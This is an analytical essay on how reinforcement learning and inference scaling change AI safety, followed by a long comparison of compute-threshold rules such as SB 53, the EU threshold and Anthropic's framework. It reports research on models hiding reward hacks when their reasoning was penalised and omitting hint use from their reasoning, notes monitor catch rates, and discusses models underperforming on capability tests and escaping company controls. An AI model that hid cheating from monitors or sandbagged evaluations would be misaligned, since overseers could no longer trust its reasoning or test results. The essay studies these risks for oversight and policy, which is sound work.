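Some of the clearest evidence on how RL can teach a model to hide cheating comes from *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied an anti-shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it.

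Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety and security report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in a fixed number of tasks, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. It would have hidden about 11 of the first 100 and about 46 of the final 126. Hidden hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly described ones fell from about 89 to about 80. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen a slight drop in hacking, even though the total had risen.

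In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and was not used for any model Google released, so the effect might be larger or smaller in a leading model.

OpenAI had found something similar in a deliberate test in 2025. Penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating, but the model stopped writing about the cheating that remained, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). The researchers urged developers not to penalise reasoning heavily, and Google says it avoids penalising its models' reasoning. Such a policy doesn't rule out accidents, so developers also need to check what their scoring software can access.

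### Reasoning that people can read

The best safety argument for the shift is that written reasoning makes models easier to monitor. In the OpenAI research, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model quit tests early, while a monitor also given the model's reasoning caught 95%. The second monitor would have little advantage if the model could solve the same problems without writing anything.

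draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that better pre-training produces exactly such models. The post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity after pre-training can later do more without written reasoning. If that is right, a developer that relies on RL and a weaker base model will get a model that has to write more of its work down. Design changes can add to the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs its calculations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more work before it writes each token.

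Draganover and Kaplan disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan is worried about what heavy RL teaches a model to do, while draganover is concerned with whether anyone would notice the misbehavior. Both could be right, in which case a shift to RL would produce models that misbehave more often but whose misbehavior is easier to detect.

They would be easier to catch only if the reasoning reflected what the model was doing, and often it doesn't. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions that included hints about the answers. When the model changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned using the hint only about one time in four, Naru News reports. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) nevertheless describes written reasoning as a boon for safety researchers. This result is compatible with OpenAI's 95%, because following a hint takes one easy step, which a model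 can leave out of its reasoning. A long attack on a computer network takes many steps, and a model can't leave out as much if it needs to write them down to keep track of them.

Nobody knows how long models will continue to rely on reasoning. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting "further degradation" in today's main auditing methods as pre-training loss nears 0.70, perhaps in 2027, and expecting models to get better at recognising tests. Slow progress in pre-training kept reasoning useful from 2023 to 2025, but Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in OpenAI's pre-training to GPT-5.3, so the slow period has already ended at one leading company.

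Models may also learn to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. So written reasoning became less dependable before anyone had measured the change, although a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone. The decline doesn't seem steady, since newer models score lower.

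### Abilities that are expensive to use

Inference scaling could give society more time to adapt. Ord argues that if the first human-level AI systems depend on heavy inference, they may cost more to run than hiring people to do the same work. Governments could then see demonstrations, and researchers could study the systems, before companies used them widely. If the systems' abilities came from pre-training instead, they might be cheap to run from the start. Their owner could make large profits immediately and spend them on chips to run more copies.

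Few employers would buy a system that does a job as well as a person earning $50 an hour but costs $500 an hour to run. If the price of a given ability falls five- to tenfold a year, the system would cost as much as the person after 12 to 17 months. Until then, a company selling access could also restrict the largest budgets to customers whose identity it has verified.

Because of the same high cost, testers with small budgets can miss a dangerous ability that someone who needs only one success could still afford to use. The seller's restrictions also don't apply to open-weight models. Ord adds that access would become less equal, since people who could pay for more inference would get better answers.

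AI companies may be among the first to find such a system worth its price. An automated researcher that costs ten times as much as a person could still pay for itself if it found a better training method a few months before a competitor did. The delay would then apply to everyone except the companies whose work most needs oversight. Ord expects that heavy use of inference during training would leave governments knowing less about the most advanced models and could bring transformative AI sooner.

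### Slower growth and smaller models

Smaller training runs may appeal to people who want more time for safety research, because abilities should grow more slowly if training compute does. Larsen and colleagues support a cap on pre-training partly for that reason. But in 2024, progress sped up while many leading developers were keeping their training runs within about three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April of that year. The length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing 40% faster that October.

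The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. It shows that progress can speed up while training runs stop growing, though progress might have been faster still if developers had combined these methods with much larger runs. A binding cap might work differently, as Ivanov's estimate of roughly half the usual rate of progress suggests.

Smaller models are cheaper to study. To learn how a change in pre-training affects behaviour, researchers may need to train the same model several times. At the rental price assumed earlier, five runs of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $70 million, while five of 10^27 would cost $7 billion. Universities and other outsiders can do some of this work with open weights, without paying for pre-training.

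But findings from a small model may not apply to a large one, and Anthropic's audits showed that small models aren't necessarily better behaved. The benefit for research therefore depends on the leading models being small too. If companies keep their largest models private and release only small distilled ones, outsiders won't be able to study the leading ones.

### Large runs as a warning sign

A very large training run is hard to keep secret. It takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the company has to arrange power, data centres and money well in advance. Staff and suppliers know that a run is coming, and a regulator can plan to test the model when training ends. Reinforcement learning and experiments with new methods give less warning because they can consist of many smaller jobs.

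Large training runs were already an imperfect warning sign. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it had abilities in mathematics and programming that earlier models lacked. Someone watching for large runs would have been right to pay attention to it, and to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. But they would have expected more from GPT-4.5 than it delivered, and would have missed o1 and o3.

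By January 2025, Caputo had pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws and draft laws in the United States, the EU, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that new abilities would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Losing large runs as a warning is therefore serious mainly where nothing has replaced them.

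Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three possible replacements: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. A rise in AI's share of the research could indicate faster progress even if no training run got larger. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance.

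These figures are harder for outsiders to check than the construction of a data centre, because the company chooses the definitions and collects the data. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, which would help at Anthropic but not at a competitor that refused similar access.

### Disagreements about facts and values

Researchers could settle much of the argument about RL by training two models to similar levels of ability, one with more pre-training and the other with more RL, and then measuring how often each cheats and how often a monitor detects it. The cheating rate would test Kaplan's concern, and the detection rate would test draganover's. Estimates of how much warning there is before abilities spread will also improve as more models come out.

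Better evidence wouldn't settle whether wider access is good, because people who agree on every forecast could still want different policies depending on which risk they fear most. Pilz and colleagues expect cheaper training to bring a broader range of uses, because small research groups and individuals have interests that large companies don't share. Someone who mainly fears a few companies gaining too much power will count wider access as a major benefit, while someone who mainly fears a single catastrophic misuse will see it as the main danger.

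Delay raises a similar disagreement. If only rich customers can afford a human-level system for a year, governments get time to prepare, but patients and scientists who could have benefited go without it. People who agree on the size of the risk of disaster can still disagree about how much benefit to give up to lower it, because that depends on their values.

### When the shift helps and when it harms

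The shift helps safety most when a model still has to write out its reasoning to do anything dangerous, and its developer rewards results without penalising what the reasoning says. Overseers must also read the reasoning and be able to stop the model. When developers rely on more compute at inference, the benefit depends on testers using as much compute as a determined attacker would, and on the provider controlling who can use more than was tested.

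A shift away from large training runs does the most harm when a developer builds powerful models through RL on flawed tasks, uses them internally and reports little beyond training compute. Nobody outside the company would then anticipate a model's new ability, and the company's own monitors might miss cheating the model learned from the flawed tasks. Efficiency gains make this worse if the ability helps attackers more than defenders and someone soon publishes the weights of a model that has it.

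As of late 2026, Google and OpenAI have published evidence against penalising models' written reasoning, and outside evaluators are beginning to work inside some companies. But pre-training is improving quickly again while heavy RL continues, so models may keep the bad behaviour that RL can produce but no longer reason in readable text, which would make that behaviour harder to catch.

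## Which rules would give less reason to stay below a line?

Rules that apply to a large company as a whole give it the least reason to keep a particular model small, because training a smaller model doesn't free it from its duties. But every alternative to a plain compute threshold encourages some new kind of avoidance, and those that track danger most closely are also the hardest to apply before a model exists.

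### California's tests for a definition

When the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training or releasing a model if a definition applies to them, whether this is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. It must also consider comments from academics, industry and the open-source community. The law's heavier duties are meant for "well-resourced" developers.

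The table also covers avoidance, which the list omits. A definition could do well on every listed test and still reward companies for stopping just below a threshold.

| Rule | Reason to keep a model below the threshold | Known before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main burden | New way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, large developers only | Weak | Yes | Money easily, compute partly | A few large developers | Split the company or reclassify revenue |
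| Company-based duties | None for any one model | Yes | Mostly, from accounts | Large companies, even if AI is a sideline | Move research into a separate company |
| Teacher's compute counts | Weaker for distilled models | Yes, if the company owns the teacher | With the owner's records | Sellers of small versions of large models | Use a teacher that doesn't count |
| Compute adjusted for efficiency | Weaker for efficient models | Only on a fixed schedule | Poorly | Smaller developers, as the threshold falls | Hide efficient methods |
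| Capability tests | No reason to save compute | No | With access to the model | Every developer, without a first filter | Underperform, or avoid the tested ability |
| Duties during training | Slightly stronger | Yes, from planned compute | Poorly until training ends | Developers already above the threshold | Understate the plan or run fewer tests |

### A lower threshold for large developers

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (June 2026) proposed combining a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. The duties would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the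 companies the duties would cover.

This proposal would exempt small companies, which have the strongest financial reason to stay below the EU's threshold. That would also address much of David Sacks's objection about start-ups. For large developers, the lower threshold would make avoidance more expensive. A company whose most profitable model takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP loses nothing by staying below California's threshold. Under the simple profit model used earlier, stopping at 10^25 FLOP would cost it about $57 million. Anthropic's proposed duties are heavier than California's, but complying with them would have to cost more than ten times the $5 million assumed earlier before stopping at 10^25 became more profitable.

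A large developer would also gain less from keeping one of its models small. Anthropic wants a risk report every six months that covers every model a company offers to customers, so the report would still include a distilled model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The developer would avoid only the separate report that accompanies the release of some larger models.

The size test is also open to dispute. Companies already report total revenue, but "AI-derived" revenue is harder to separate when a company adds a chatbot to office software its customers already paid for. The alternative test, based on research spending, would catch some companies that play down their AI revenue, but they could also dispute which research counts.

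A company could stay below the line more directly by splitting itself into separate entities. SB 53 partly addresses this by combining a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, but its compute test mentions only the "person" who trains the model. One subsidiary could therefore pre-train a model and another add reinforcement learning (RL), with neither using more than 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding affiliates to the compute test.

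### Duties for companies rather than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Under such a rule, distilling a model, training it more efficiently or using more compute for inference doesn't change whether a company is covered. The rule can also cover internal models and experiments that today's compute counts leave out.

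A company could still cut its research budget to avoid the duties. Suppose the duties began at $1 billion a year of AI research spending, and the value of research rose with the logarithm of spending. By the earlier formula, a company planning to spend $1.1 billion would lose about $5 million in profit by cutting its budget to $1 billion, and one planning to spend $1.2 billion would lose about $19 million. If the duties cost $5 million, only companies planning to exceed the limit by about 10% or less would gain by cutting their budgets. At the EU's compute threshold, by contrast, a newcomer could gain by cutting a planned run in half.

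Avoidance should also be rarer under rules based on company size because companies generally want to grow, as Ball noted in his 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional. He acknowledged, though, that economists have found plenty of incentive problems in these rules too.

A company's size is a poor guide to what it is building. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published before SB 53 passed, warned that company-based thresholds might catch large firms that are only exploring AI. It also advised against relying on compute alone. Anthropic's combination addresses the first problem because it would not cover a bank that spends $1 billion on AI without training a large model.

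Neither approach deals well with a small company that builds a dangerous model. DeepSeek spent only about $5.6 million on V3's final training run, and specialised biology models can cost far less. A large company could also pay an independent laboratory to do its riskiest research, and a rule about affiliates might not cover a contractor the company doesn't own.

### Counting the teacher

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting the compute used for teacher models and data preparation. It also argues against excluding recomputation and discarded versions, because developers could use these exclusions to hide much of their work. The European Commission's guidelines let developers omit recomputation and the teacher's training.

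Counting the teacher's training compute toward a distilled student's total would remove most of the benefit of selling only the student. In the earlier example, the student's total would rise from 3% of California's threshold to about 125%. But the full amount would be added to every student's total, so a company that distilled ten small models from that teacher would have ten models above the threshold, even if one of them could only sort email. New York's abandoned clause avoided this by covering only students with capabilities similar to the teacher's, but someone would have had to test for that similarity.

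The paper's principles also exclude openly available resources. If that exclusion covered open-weight teacher models, companies would have a reason to distil from another developer's open model or to publish their own model's weights. A rule meant to track strong abilities could then encourage companies to make them available to everyone.

### Adjusting compute for efficiency

Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year as training methods improve. If they published the schedule in advance, developers could plan for it, but lawmakers would first have to agree on a rate. Reason Foundation cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 3.5 × 10^25 after two years. Epoch AI's best guess at the rate would lower it to 10^24 over the same period.

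A falling threshold would soon cover smaller companies. If each year the threshold fell threefold and chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective, the cheapest run above it would cost about $8 million in two years, compared with $140 million today. A fixed threshold also covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

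Regulators could instead estimate each model's effective compute, meaning the amount a standard training method would have needed to match the model. If the estimates were accurate, a developer would gain no legal advantage from training more efficiently. Heim and Koessler think effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute but is much harder to measure. The estimate depends heavily on which method is the standard, and a developer with an unusually efficient method would have a reason to conceal it.

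### Triggers based on capability tests

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Anthropic also thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Under such a rule, two equally dangerous models would have the same status even if one took a tenth as much compute as the other.

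But regulators can't apply a rule based on test results before a model is trained, and the results depend on how much computation the model may use during the test. A trigger set at a 20% success rate would not cover AISI's illustrative hacking model at 2 million tokens per attempt, but would cover it at 20 million. The law would therefore also have to specify how many tokens and what tools the model gets.

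A developer could then give the model weak instructions during testing or train it to do badly on the test. The EU already gives companies some reason to do this, because a company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can contest the model's status by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

Developers could also keep a model from learning the tested ability, for instance by removing material on hacking from the training data. That would make the model safer if the ability were really gone. It would also make the model less useful for defending computers, and if the weights were open, anyone might be able to train the ability back in.

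The choice of evaluator also matters. Hashim reports that Anthropic's October draft bill would let outside evaluators certify their own qualifications, and quotes legal researcher Charlie Bullock's warning that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Anthropic's June framework had suggested setting standards for evaluators, possibly licensing them, and sometimes assigning them to companies at random. Random assignment would reduce evaluators' incentive to be lenient, because companies couldn't choose the most lenient one.

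### Models still in training

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for changes to SB 53 that address when the duties begin. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law. It wanted monitoring during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's own controls.

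SB 53 already treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. If a company spreads a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations evenly over 90 days, the model won't pass the threshold until day 60. On a strict reading, it isn't a frontier model until then, even if it can already attack other computers.

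OpenAI's amendment could fix this for models expected to cross the threshold, but not for those that stay below it. It would also give companies slightly more reason to stay below, because crossing would bring more duties. A company could also declare a plan for 9 × 10^25 FLOP and extend the run later. Chip reservations and budgets would help investigators judge whether the company had declared its real plan.

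Duties that apply during evaluation could have the worse side effect of discouraging tests. A company that thoroughly tests a model's hacking ability is more likely to cause an incident it has to report, so it could reduce its legal risk by testing less. Lawmakers would therefore need to require the tests as well as the reports. OpenAI's proposed definition is also narrow, because an escape that put no confidential data at risk might still go unreported.

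### Compute as a first filter

To address these difficulties, Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as a first filter and leaving the rest to testing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and can't replace one another.

Transformer defended the same two-stage system after the SB 1047 veto, arguing that without a filter every start-up would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. If a test costs $500,000, as assumed earlier, testing the 33 models that had exceeded the EU's threshold by June 2025 would cost $16.5 million. Testing 1,000 models would cost $500 million, most of it spent on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

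If Sara Hooker is right that compute is a poor proxy for risk, compute thresholds may select the wrong models. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper misjudged what thresholds are for, but their advice to count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning used so little compute. If lawmakers had followed it, developers could now use unlimited reinforcement learning without getting closer to a threshold.

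Ball argued for dropping thresholds because regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising a threshold to match the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he said already tested their models seriously. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. He preferred to adapt existing law and develop voluntary standards and guidance on testing. His objection to raising the threshold looks weaker now that OpenAI's models have attacked Hugging Face, because a company that tests its models can still lose control of them.

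Ball would have kept reporting requirements for the largest training runs, which is part of what Heim and Koessler want from a compute threshold used as a first filter. They differ mainly over whether further regulation should follow, which also determines how much reason companies have to stay below the threshold.

### What governments have decided

California's November 2026 proposals combine baseline standards for all AI companies with independent oversight of "powerful AI models". Unless the baseline standards are light, they could burden small developers. The Governor's announcement gives no compute figure for "powerful". The summary of the Carnegie Endowment's November report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years, but it doesn't recommend a particular threshold.

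The EU's threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in October, according to Rijo, although the Commission can change it without new legislation from the European Parliament and national governments. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Congress could narrow California's choice by adopting a federal definition, because the department would then have to align its recommendations with that definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The draft Great American AI Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, while Anthropic's draft sets it at 10^25.
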